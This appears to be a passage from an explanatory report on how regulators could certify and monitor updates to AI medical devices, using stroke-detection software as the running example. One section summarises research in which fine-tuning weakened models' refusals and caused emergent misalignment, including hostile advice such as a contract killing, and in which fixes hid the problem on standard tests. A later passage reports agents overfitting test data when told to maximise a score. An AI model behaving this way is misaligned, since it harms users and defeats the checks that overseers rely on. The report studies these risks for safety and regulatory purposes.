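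The best medical evidence comes from breast screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, an FDA-cleared commercial program, on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version was more accurate overall. Of 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 58 gained the highest risk score under the newer version and 11 lost it. Of 200 cancers found between screenings, 23 gained the highest score and 24 lost it.

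The update therefore helped most with cancers that radiologists were already finding. Among the cancers they had missed, where software could help most, as many lost the top score as gained it. In 20 of the 24 that lost it, both radiologists had read the mammogram as normal, so the old version might have given the only warning. Losing the top score doesn't necessarily mean a cancer would be missed, because the study didn't test how radiologists would have used either version. Reporting only the improved accuracy would have hidden this pattern.

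### Narrow training with broad effects

Device makers often adapt a general language model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. The supplier may have good evidence that the original model refuses dangerous requests, but it is doubtful that this evidence still applies after fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards, though less than harmful data does.

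Later experiments found the same in medicine. In one, reported in *SafeTune* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on a medical exam fell only slightly, from 52.5 to 50.6 percent, but the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0 to 57.5 percent. A maker that retested only medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

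The effect of medical training on safety varies a great deal between models. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares a Llama model with two medical versions of it. The original gave unsafe responses 1.6 percent of the time, one medical version 4.8 percent, and the other, UltraMedical, 61.2 percent. Yet in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tests models as controllers for a care robot, UltraMedical models were consistently safer than the models they came from, while several other medical models were less safe. The result seems to depend on the test as well as the training, so a manufacturer can't safely apply either paper's conclusion to a different product.

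In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026, first released in February 2025), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes that the answers didn't mention. They then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as suggesting a contract killing to someone tired of their husband. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions, while a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 did about 50 percent of the time.

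In control experiments, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, such as for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns the apparent intent behind the examples as well as their content. Others have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised a larger Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent.

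These results are limited because Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions themselves and used another AI model as the judge. They also caution that their tests may not predict harm in practical use. A follow-up study cited in their paper found that the effect appeared only when at least 75 percent of the code examples were insecure. A carefully prepared medical dataset is unlikely to contain that proportion of bad examples by accident. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to minor features of the training data. For example, retraining on good examples quickly removed the effect, but this result depended largely on the length of the responses.

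More troubling for certification, a repair can hide the problem. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that common remedies, such as diluting the bad data or adding harmless training afterwards, stopped the misaligned answers on general tests but not on prompts that resembled the original training data. A device maker therefore needs to test safety in the format and setting of its own product, even if the model has passed a standard test.

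The stroke software gives a score and doesn't converse, so it can't give bad advice, but the lesson still applies to its classifier. After retraining the classifier on scans from one new hospital, the maker should also check how it performs on patients at the other hospitals.

### Ways to limit the retesting

Engineers have several methods for avoiding a full retest after every change. The oldest is impact analysis, in which they trace which requirements, components and tests depend on the part that changed. It is best at identifying what the maker does not need to retest. It works well for conventional code because tools can list which functions call which others, but Sculley and colleagues noted that comparable tools for data were far less common. Even a complete map of dependencies has limited value for a learned model, because it can show that a classifier depends on a foundation model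 but not how a new foundation model will affect it.

A modular safety case builds on the same idea. A safety case is a structured argument that a product is safe, with evidence for each claim. In the modular version, each component has its own argument, which includes premises about the other components. After a change, only the arguments whose premises no longer hold need to be reviewed again. For the stroke software, one claim might be that the classifier catches at least 90 percent of blockages, with the premise that it receives numbers from release 4 of the foundation model. That premise still holds after a security patch to the intake if the output is identical, but switching to release 5 of the foundation model makes it false.

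This method lets reviewers see in advance which evidence a change would invalidate. But it only organises evidence, and it fails if the premises are incomplete. For example, before version 7 of CAD4TB, a screening programme might easily have based its threshold on the premise that "the software ranks patients accurately", when the threshold really depended on scores keeping the same scale.

In end-to-end regression testing, the maker runs the old and new versions of the whole product on the same stored cases and examines every difference, so nobody needs to have listed the premises first. This would have exposed the CAD4TB mismatch at once. It would also have exposed the problem with patients who had no laboratory results, if someone had looked at them separately. It can't reveal problems with types of patients missing from the stored cases.

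Testing only the cases most likely to flip would take less work, but Sheng and Lu found no signal that reliably predicts flips across tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of questions back to the old model. In three trials, this caught between 29 and 40 percent of the flips when they used the better of two signals. Overall accuracy clearly improved in only one trial, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a maker would probably do worse.

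Another approach is to freeze the old model and train a small add-on. Which evidence this preserves depends on where the add-on acts. If it doesn't change the model's scores for a defined group of patients, the evidence about those scores still holds. Siddappa and colleagues tested an add-on of this kind, which kept patients without laboratory results in the same relative order. Other patients could still move above them in the ranking, and fixes that protected only this order helped very little. Separate alert thresholds for patients with and without results worked much better, restoring most or all of the lost catch rate with almost no downside.

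An add-on that acts inside the model offers less protection. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which the smallest common type of add-on produced misaligned answers across many subjects, even though the original model's weights stayed frozen. A reviewer therefore shouldn't treat a frozen base model as evidence that its behaviour is unchanged.

Finally, developers can train the new model to make fewer flips. Yan and colleagues trained a new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images the old one had classified correctly. On a standard image test, the flip rate fell from 6.44 to 2.35 percent of all images, while the error rate hardly changed. Averaging the outputs of many networks lowered the flip rate to 1.70 percent but took about 16 times as many parameters. Cacioli reports that Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) reduced flips in language models by up to 40 percent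 with a compatibility add-on.

None of these methods eliminates flips. Some researchers start from a formula that caps the flip rate, but *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes how one such method relaxes the cap into a training goal, so the cap may not hold for new patients. The developer also needs access to the old model's outputs and control over the new model's training. The maker of the stroke software has both for its own classifier, but its supplier has no particular reason to preserve performance on strokes.

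### Replacing the stroke software's foundation model

Suppose the supplier releases a new foundation model that turns each scan into 1,000 numbers, just as the old one did. A check of the file format would pass, but training determines what each number means. The 17th number might have risen with the density of a blood vessel in the old model and might now reflect the patient's age. The old classifier's scores will probably be close to meaningless with the new model, so the maker has to retrain the classifier.

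| Evidence from the original clearance | Does it still hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The intake rejects incomplete scans and resists malicious files | Yes | The intake and the files it receives are the same |
| The display is readable and correctly worded | Yes | Its text and layout are the same |
| Faster treatment helps stroke patients | Yes | It doesn't depend on the software |
| Alerts arrive quickly enough | No | The new model may take longer to run |
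| The software catches enough blockages | No | Both the numbers and the classifier are new |
| It works for each scanner brand and age group | No | An overall gain can hide a loss in one group |
| The alert threshold gives a tolerable number of false alarms | No | The scores may have a new scale |
| The display points to the right part of the scan | Probably not | The software may use the model's numbers to locate it |
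| The stroke team responds well to alerts | Perhaps | It depends on whether the alerts change in number or kind |

Nearly all the clinical tests in this table would have to be repeated because they measure the process from scan to alert, and the foundation model runs near the start of it. A modular safety case would lead to the same list of tests to repeat. It would save the maker from repeating the tests of the intake and the display's layout, which were probably among the cheaper ones.

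The maker can reuse its test materials more than its results. It already has test scans with confirmed diagnoses, a written protocol and a record of how the cleared version scored every scan. Assembling these costs much more than rerunning software on stored scans. But if the supplier trained the new model on some of the same scans, the maker needs new ones.

It should also compare the versions patient by patient. Suppose the cleared version caught 46 of 50 blockages and the new one catches 47, including all four that the old version missed, but misses three that the old version caught. A regulator might reasonably accept the update if those three cases have nothing in common. But if all three came from the same brand of scanner, hospitals with that scanner may be better off keeping the old version, even though the new one catches more blockages overall.

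The maker's other imaging products are also affected because they share the foundation model. Each has its own classifier, thresholds and clinical tests, so with five such products, a single decision by the supplier invalidates five sets of clinical results.

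## Testing a long series of updates without losing ground

A maker that repeats every clinical test for every new version can still end up with a worse product. Suppose the stroke software catches 92 percent of blockages when the FDA clears it, and the maker releases a new version every month. The maker accepts each version if it is no more than one percentage point worse than the last, because a loss that small seems harmless. After a year the software may catch only 80 percent of blockages, even though every version passed.

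Few makers update medical AI this often yet. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) cites a finding that only 2 percent of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data. The evidence on long series of updates therefore comes mostly from mathematics and simulations.

### Gradual decline

If sensitivity starts at *s* and each update may lose up to *m* points, it can fall to *s* − *km* after *k* updates, which here is 92 − 12 × 1 = 80. The same decline can happen with drugs when each new one only has to be nearly as good as the previous one, and drug researchers call it "bio-creep".

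The FDA already requires makers to compare each change with the last cleared version, which prevents this. With that fixed baseline and a one-point margin, no update with a sensitivity below 91 percent is allowed.

But a fixed baseline doesn't protect later improvements. If the sixth version catches 96 percent of blockages, the seventh could drop to 91 percent and still pass. Adding a comparison with the most recent version only slows the loss, since sensitivity could still fall one point per update until it reached 91 percent. To keep the gain, the maker has to compare each new version with every version it has approved, which raises the floor to 95 percent.

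### Repeated chances and error budgets

A harmful update can also pass by luck. Makers usually design a test so that an unacceptable version has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. If a maker submits *G* such versions and each passes independently with probability *η*, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − *η*)^*G*. With *η* = 0.05 and 20 harmful updates, this is about 64 percent. If only five of the 20 were harmful, it would still be about 23 percent.

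The remedy is an error budget, in which the regulator sets a limit on the total chance of approving any harmful update and divides that limit among the tests. With a budget of 5 percent split evenly across 20 updates, each test may have an error rate of up to 0.25 percent.

If nobody knows how many updates will come, the shares can shrink over time. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give update number *r* a share proportional to 1/*r*². With a 5 percent budget, the first update gets about 3 percent and the tenth 0.03 percent, and the shares never add up to more than 5 percent. They tested this on two AI data analysts, one for drug studies and one for product experiments, while another model kept proposing changes. The agents were supposed to report a false positive at most 5 percent of the time. Their rates reached 9.8 and 18.3 percent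 without the checks, but stayed at or below 4.5 percent with the checks.

That method tests each update on newly simulated data for which the right answer is known. A computer can generate such data for a statistical test, but simulated brain scans would be a poor substitute for patients, so the maker of the stroke software needs real cases.

### Six policies for approving updates

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, compared six ways of approving updates automatically. One of their motivating examples is ContaCT, a real product that, like the stroke software, alerts specialists to suspected blockages. They called an update acceptable if it raised sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy patients the software correctly doesn't flag) and lowered neither by more than 5 points.

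They ran 50 simulations of each situation. In one, the developer kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered. In a third, the developer retrained a model as more data arrived.

| Policy | When it approves an update | Worsening proposals: final sensitivity | Rising and falling proposals: final sensitivity | Accumulating data: average sensitivity |
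|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Always | No better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset | Acceptable next to the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | Acceptable next to the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | Acceptable next to every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | As BAC, but proven improvements replenish the budget | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
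| Fixed | Never | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |

When the proposed updates got worse over time, Reset lost about 7 points of sensitivity to bio-creep. Baseline avoided that but lost gains when the quality of the proposals rose and fell. BAC, short for "bad approval count", did well in both situations, but it was cautious and approved good updates more slowly. When the updates were good, patients' average sensitivity was almost 10 points higher under blind approval than under BAC, although all the policies that allowed updates ended up at about 95 percent.

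BAC works as follows:

1. The developer proposes a new version, which can't change during the test, and sets a deadline for approving it.
2. The policy gives the test a share of the error budget. The shares of all tests in a moving window, 15 rounds long in the simulations, may not exceed the total.
3. It compares the new version with every approved version on newly collected patient data, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first comparison that the new version fails.
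4. If the data are inconclusive, it repeats the comparisons as more patients arrive, until the deadline. If it approves another version in the meantime, it adds that version to the list.
5. A version that passes every comparison replaces the current one.
6. When a test leaves the window, its share returns to the budget.

Feng and colleagues proved that the expected number of bad approvals in any window stays within the budget, which they set at 0.2. A bad approval is one that is unacceptable compared with at least one earlier approved version. Because the comparisons run in a fixed order, a bad version can be approved only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail. The chance of this is no greater than that test's share of the budget, and the shares in a window add up to no more than the budget.

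BABR instead limits bad approvals relative to the number of versions that have proved better than the previous best. It suits a regulator that will tolerate an occasional drop if the product improves overall.

Both guarantees assume that the patients stay much the same. In a simulation where the ranking of old and new versions kept changing, BAC approved versions that were worse on average. Mean sensitivity was 68.7 percent, compared with 71.2 percent when the original was left unchanged.

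### How many patients a test needs

All of this depends on measuring sensitivity precisely. If a product catches a share *p* of *n* stroke cases, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 400 cases and a sensitivity of 92 percent, the margin is 2.7 points, too wide to detect a one-point loss. A margin of one point needs about 2,800 stroke cases. If 5 percent of scanned patients have a blockage, a hospital network would have to collect about 56,000 scans to find that many.

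A paired comparison, in which both versions read the same scans, can need far fewer cases. When both versions catch or miss the same stroke, that case has no effect on the difference between them, so only the disagreements matter. Let *d* be the share of stroke cases on which they disagree and *m* the non-inferiority margin. To have an 80 percent chance of passing an equally good version, and a 5 percent chance of passing one that is worse by the full margin, the maker needs roughly

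*n* = 6.2 × *d* / *m*².

With a margin of 2 points and the two versions disagreeing on 4 percent of cases, the paired test needs about 620 stroke cases. Testing the versions on separate groups of patients would take about 2,300 cases per version. The paired test's advantage shrinks as disagreement grows, and at 10 percent it needs about 1,550 cases.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the same fact to save experts' time. Both versions run on ordinary incoming cases, and experts determine the right answer only for a sample of the cases where the versions disagree. In replayed data, a typical audit needed 327 expert answers instead of 2,906. If the share of cases where the versions disagree is smaller than the permitted loss of accuracy, the audit needs no expert answers.

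That shortcut would be risky for the stroke software. Suppose the two versions differ on 30 of 10,000 scans. Overall accuracy on the 10,000 can't have fallen by more than 0.3 percentage points, but if 500 of the patients had a blockage and all 30 differences were newly missed strokes, sensitivity would have fallen by 6 percentage points. Experts should therefore read those 30 scans, which is still much less work than reading all 10,000.

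A small test set is especially dangerous if the maker only has to show that testing found no significant harm. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which a new model is 20 points worse, the permitted loss is 5 points, and the test has a standard error of 10 points. A rule that releases the model unless the test detects harm would release it 56 percent of the time. A non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the loss is within the permitted 5 points, would release it less than 0.1 percent of the time.

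In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on images of handwritten digits, the stricter test rejected every update, including some that had improved average accuracy, because there were too few test images. The test is also harder to pass when a maker must show non-inferiority separately for each scanner brand or age group.

### How a reused test set wears out

Since confirmed stroke cases are scarce, a maker will want to reuse them. Suppose its engineers test 100 variants of the classifier on the same 400 stroke cases, and every variant would catch 92 percent of blockages in new patients. Chance alone typically moves each score by about 1.4 points. If the variants' errors are independent, the best will appear to catch more than 95 percent. The engineers keep that one, make 100 variants of it, and choose the best again. The classifier gradually adapts to the peculiarities of those 400 patients.

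Even a single update can falsely appear to be an improvement if the developer uses the same data to choose among candidates and to judge the winner. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) reports that 20 percent of the updates accepted this way on 12 clinical tasks brought no real improvement. That share fell to zero when separate parts of the data were used to choose and judge the update and the gain had to exceed a minimum. The 12 tasks came from only six sources, so the clinical result is uncertain. Across all the datasets, between 38 and 64 percent of apparent gains of half a point or less were false, compared with at most 4 percent of gains above two points.

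Hiding the scores helps but doesn't solve the problem, because a developer can learn even from a simple pass or fail. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), written by a team that included four FDA researchers, simulated a developer who exploited this. The developer started with the best possible model and proposed 50 changes, all unacceptable, on a test set of 100 cases. With a 10 percent error rate for each test, the procedure approved at least one bad change 75 percent of the time. By the end, it reported that ranking accuracy, the measure used earlier for the tuberculosis software, had improved by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

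They treat the possible histories of test results as a tree. After one test there are two possible histories, a pass or a fail, and after two tests there are four. Fifteen tests allow 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 different comparisons, although the developer will make only 15 of them. If the error budget covers the whole tree, the guarantee holds whatever the developer does with the results.

An even split gives each comparison only a tiny share of the allowed chance of error, so good updates often fail. Feng and colleagues gave larger shares to more likely histories of approvals and rejections, and passed an approved update's share on to later tests. They also accounted for the tendency of successive versions to make similar mistakes. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 possible updates, the even split approved two updates on average, and the improved methods approved 4.5 to 5.5. In the simulation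 with the exploitative developer, all of these methods kept the chance of any bad approval to 10 percent.

The practical harm from reusing test cases is less clear. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had an AI model propose changes to a classifier over 200 rounds with the same 2,000 test cases. Always taking the best-scoring candidate produced 75 false improvements in 30 runs, about a fifth of the accepted changes. Their own method, which also budgets for every possible history, produced none. Yet the final classifiers were almost equally good, with gains of 7.04 and 7.02 points, so the false improvements did little lasting damage.

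In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) found that AI research agents did as well or better when they learned only whether each model beat the previous best. They argue that successful methods are usually simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room to fit the quirks of a test set. But when they gave agents the test data and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 results were more than 10 percent better on those data than on unseen data. A company whose next release depends on a test score has a similar incentive, so a regulator shouldn't rely on the company's restraint.

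Detailed feedback makes overfitting easier. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved that the test set needed for safe reuse can grow exponentially with the number of criteria on which developers compare models. This is a worst case, and they leave open how often ordinary development comes near it. But makers of medical AI need detailed feedback, because a maker that learns only that its update failed can't tell which scanner brand or age group it failed on. One answer is to release the details and then retire the test set.

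### What sealed test sets would cost

An independent organisation could hold the test cases, run each version on them, and report only whether it passed. There appear to be no published prices for such a service, so this estimate is rough. Suppose each scan costs $100, with $40 to obtain and anonymise it and $60 for two expert readings, and the test set includes one scan without a blockage for every stroke case. Each stroke case then effectively costs $200.

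The maker plans 12 updates over three years, and the regulator allows a 10 percent chance of approving any harmful one. With the same 2-point margin and 4 percent disagreement as before, and an even split of the budget over every possible history, the totals are roughly these:

| When the organisation replaces the cases | Stroke cases per test set | Stroke cases over three years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
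| For every update | 1,050 | 12,600 | $2.5 million |
| Once a year | 1,360 | 4,100 | $820,000 |
| Never | 2,400 | 2,400 | $480,000 |

Reusing test data therefore costs much less than collecting fresh data for every update, even with the added cost of the stricter tests. The estimate leaves out the costs of staff, computing and security. Comparing a new version with much older ones would also require more cases, because older versions disagree with it more often. Several makers could share a test set, which would help small companies most.

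Annual replacement seems a sensible compromise, because a sealed test set also goes out of date. Hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients, so a version that passes on three-year-old scans can fail on current ones. But old cases are still useful. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), a paper written partly through a research programme at the FDA's device centre, proposes measuring "retention", or how well an updated model performs on earlier datasets. Low retention is a concern if those datasets still represent some of the product's patients, such as those at hospitals that have kept their old scanners.

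Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposes another way to deal with a changing patient population, by letting the software decline to answer. The approval policy learns from recent results how readily to accept updates, and it abstains more when performance keeps dropping. Feng proves that the average loss stays below the loss assigned to abstaining plus a chosen margin, provided that the patient population changes only gradually and the correct answers for each batch of patients arrive promptly. If the stroke software abstained, the scan would stay in the radiologist's ordinary queue.

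### Outputs with no single right answer

These calculations assume that an answer is either right or wrong. A program that drafts discharge letters could produce many good versions of the same letter, and almost any update will change the wording, so labelling only the disagreements would save nothing. Balachandran's guarantee also excludes text that a judge has to score.

The methods of Zhang and colleagues and of Sun, Zeng and colleagues still work if every letter gets a score between 0 and 1. For example, clinicians could list the facts that each letter must contain, and the score would be the share that the letter states correctly. The maker would then compare the old and new letters for the same patients. If the difference in scores has a standard deviation of 0.2, measuring the average change to within 0.01 takes about 1,500 patients.

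But a statistical guarantee about a score means little if the score is a poor measure of quality. If an AI judge gives longer letters higher scores, a version that merely writes more may pass the test. If the judge changes, the maker has to score the baseline's letters again with the new judge. Averages can also hide rare, dangerous errors, since small improvements in hundreds of letters could outweigh one tenfold error in a drug dose. A maker should therefore record separately whether each letter contains a dangerous error, and set a separate limit for such errors.

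Restricting what a language model can decide, as in UpDoc's software, also makes updates easier to test. In their work on AI analysts, Sun and colleagues consider an agent whose model may only choose among fixed routes, each ending in a decision by ordinary code. The maker tests a worst-case rule that counts a false positive whenever any permitted route would produce one. If that rule passes, the maker can replace the model without a new test, as long as the routes stay the same. This could avoid a lot of retesting, because the choice of model can greatly affect the error rate. Sun and colleagues cite an agent whose false-positive rate rose from 8 to 78 percent when a smaller Claude model replaced a larger one. The approach can't be used for discharge letters, because the model writes the text of the letter itself.

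### What a regulator could require

A certified manufacturer could release updates without individual review if it agreed to three conditions.

The cleared version would stay in working order as a fixed baseline. Each update would have to be shown to be non-inferior to that version and to every version approved since, within margins set in advance for the whole patient population and for important groups. Finding no statistically significant difference would not be enough to establish non-inferiority.

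It would also work within an error budget. Returning to an approved version would use none of this budget, so the budget would never discourage a rollback. But every new version would use some of it, which favours a few large updates over many small ones. This partly conflicts with the aim of faster repairs, so a regulator might reserve part of the budget for urgent fixes.

The regulator would have to decide whether to set the budget for each product or for the whole company. If a company has ten products, each with a 10 percent chance of a bad approval over three years, the chance of at least one bad approval is about 65 percent. A single company budget would control that risk, but each product would need a larger test than the same product from a smaller rival. Separate budgets are probably fairer, as long as the regulator knows that a certificate for a large company carries more total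 risk.

Finally, the company would test on fresh data at set intervals, perhaps once a year, and sooner if it had seen detailed results or if its patients had changed. Feng and colleagues found that their automatic policies could not control errors indefinitely without holding back too many good updates. They suggest a full review by experts every couple of years, with an automatic policy for the updates in between.

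## Monitoring certified companies and withdrawing certificates

If certified makers release updates without individual review, some bad versions will reach patients. The harm they do depends on how soon someone notices and how quickly the maker or the regulator can act.

### When the right answer arrives

The stroke software is fairly easy to monitor, because the hospital can compare its alert with the radiologist's diagnosis within hours. Software that looks for early breast cancer is much harder to monitor, because a missed tumour may be found only years later, after the maker has replaced the version that missed it. For some products, nobody ever finds out whether the output was right. A patient sent home on a program's advice, for example, may recover even if the advice was unsound.

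Without knowing any diagnoses, a manufacturer can monitor measures such as the number of alerts, the spread of scores and how often doctors dismiss an alert. These measures would have revealed the new scoring scale in the tuberculosis software described earlier almost immediately. But they would not show that a stroke product had begun to miss different patients than before if the number of alerts stayed the same.

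Averages can also hide problems at individual hospitals. Suppose 200 hospitals use the stroke software, each sees 50 blockages a year, and the software normally catches 92 percent of them. At one hospital, a new scanner lowers this to 82 percent. That hospital now has about nine misses a year instead of four, but the average for all 200 falls by only 0.05 percentage points. Nine misses at one hospital would also be weak evidence of a problem, since about three of the other hospitals would reach nine by chance. If the same scanner caused the same loss at 30 hospitals, and the maker recorded scanner brands, it would see about 22 misses a month at those hospitals instead of ten and could spot the problem within a month or so.

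### What reports and recalls leave out

The FDA's main record of harm from medical devices is a database of reports. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues found 943 reports linked to AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98 percent of them. None of the reports recorded the location of the event, and 73 percent didn't record whether the person reporting was a health professional. Only two concerned deaths, and both indicated no link to the device.

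These numbers are weak evidence of which devices are dangerous. The few devices that dominate the database may have makers that are unusually diligent about reporting. It is also impossible to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how often doctors use each device.

The format of the reports also suits AI poorly. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that tells a patient there is an 80 percent chance of disease. If the patient is healthy, the program hasn't necessarily malfunctioned. If it gives 100 patients the same estimate and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but no single patient's case shows it. The reports miss gradual decline and higher error rates in one ethnic group for the same reason.

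A rise in reports can be just as hard to interpret. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation reprinted by Tuoi Tre News, examined a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA had received eight reports about the system in roughly three years before its maker added AI, and at least 100 in the four years or so afterwards. At least ten described injuries. The current owner says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused them, and the reports can't show whether they did. The AI may have misled surgeons, or reports may have risen because more surgeons were using the system.

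Recalls are firmer evidence that something went wrong. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 3,934 medical device recalls from 2020 to 2024 (*Medical Device Recalls*, 2025), but manufacturers had identified the problem in 96 percent of them. A regulator that certifies companies therefore relies heavily on their willingness to look for faults and admit them.

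*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43 percent came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Greater vigilance may explain part of that gap, but it is still a reason not to treat a company's size as a sign of quality.

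In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted 43 recalled devices among 903. Their count probably differs from others because they used different dates and matching methods. Half of the recalls came more than 458 days after authorisation. Problems with how people used the devices were among the strongest warning signs, and an assessor who tested only the algorithm would miss them. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in the FDA's database and no safety notice from any of the 18 European countries in the study, so a regulator relying on public reports would have had no warning about them.

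The two studies differ on whether better evidence before sale prevents recalls. The first found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. In the second, makers recalled 7.8 percent of devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one, but the link was weak after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences.

Inspections can reveal problems that companies have not reported. GAO describes an FDA investigator who visited a maker of warming blankets in 2023 and learned that some of the blankets had burned patients. The company had not reported the burns and had no proper procedure for reporting them. Under a certification scheme, such inspections would need to continue after the appraisal.

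### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about generative AI devices in exchange for stronger monitoring, MedTech Dive reports. Manufacturers would be responsible for the monitoring, perhaps with help from clinicians, hospitals and insurers. According to Arnold & Porter, possible methods include rerunning standard tests at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for a decline in performance.

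The value of such an exchange depends on how quickly it helps makers find faults. The 200 hospitals in the example see 10,000 blockages a year. If an update lowers the catch rate from 92 to 82 percent everywhere, the software misses about 83 more blockages each month. That adds up to about 1,250 extra misses if the maker takes 15 months to find the fault, roughly the median time to recall in the study by Ren and colleagues, compared with 83 if it takes one month. Radiologists would still find most of these blockages, but with the delay the software is supposed to prevent.

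The exchange therefore looks reasonable for products whose errors are discovered within days and do limited harm, but much worse for a cancer detector, whose maker might wait years for the evidence.

The FDA also might not go through with it. Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but in practice the agency has "been reluctant to adopt this trade-off". Its refusal of Harrison.ai's petition fits that pattern. The agency also may not yet know what to ask of makers, because the lawyer Linda Malek reports that it was still inviting suggestions in September 2025 on how to measure AI devices' performance in actual use.

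Caution is understandable given how little monitoring the FDA can do itself. A 2012 law required the FDA to build an active system that searches health records and insurance claims for signs of harm, instead of waiting for reports. Twelve years later, GAO's *Medical Devices* (2024) found the agency preparing to start with two devices. Hospitals rarely record the codes that identify individual devices, so it is hard to tell which patients a faulty one has affected. The system would cost about $8 million a year. The FDA proposed paying for monitoring with the fees it collects from manufacturers, but ICIJ's *US government audit identifies 'challenges' in FDA's monitoring of medical devices* reports that the industry did not agree.

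The FDA is also short of staff. Reuters found that one unit specialising in AI had lost about 15 of its 40 scientists in early 2025, although the government says it is recruiting. 24x7, a trade magazine, reports that the agency often skips in-person checks on whether a recall has worked. If the FDA accepted weaker evidence before sale without fixing these problems, patients would have less protection both before and after sale.

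### What withdrawing a certificate should do

In Europe, a notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements and doesn't correct the problem in time. A scheme for AI companies would need to define in advance what triggers each step. These are possible rules for the stroke software's maker.

| Event | Immediate step | Effect on the certificate |
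|---|---|---|
| An update misses more strokes than its test predicted, and the maker reports it promptly | The maker restores the last approved version | None |
| This happens again within a year | The maker restores the last approved version | The regulator reviews every update until the maker has improved its testing |
| The shared foundation model proves faulty | Every product that uses it returns to an earlier release or shuts down | The regulator suspends the platform's certificate |
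| The maker hides a fault or sends false data | The regulator checks all the maker's products | The regulator withdraws it |

The first row matters because a company that loses its certificate whenever it admits a mistake will admit fewer of them.

Going back to the earlier version is the quickest remedy, but it isn't always possible. That version may have a security hole that the update closed, or need a foundation model that the supplier has retired. With a shared platform, the maker also has to restore the matching classifier and threshold in every product, and someone needs a register of which hospitals run which versions.

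Withdrawing a certificate gets harder as more people depend on the company. A regulator may hesitate to act against a firm whose ten products run in hundreds of hospitals, especially if there is no substitute. A company that loses its certificate should return to ordinary review for future changes, but its existing products should be taken out of use only if they are themselves dangerous. A regulator could then suspend a certificate early without leaving hospitals short of software.

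The FDA can order a recall of a dangerous product, but it must first order the maker to stop distribution and then offer it a hearing. According to GAO, the FDA has used this power four times since 1990, and not since 1992. Companies nearly always recall products voluntarily, perhaps partly because the FDA could order them to.

### The platform designation that lasted 46 days

The FDA has revoked one platform technology designation, which it had granted to Sarepta Therapeutics on 2 June 2025 for AAVrh74, an engineered virus that carries genes into patients' cells. Congress created this designation for medicines in December 2022 to streamline the review of later products that share a technology. AABB's *FDA Grants First Platform Technology Designation to Sarepta's Viral Vector* (2025) explains that the technology must be well understood, reproducible and usable in several of a company's products.

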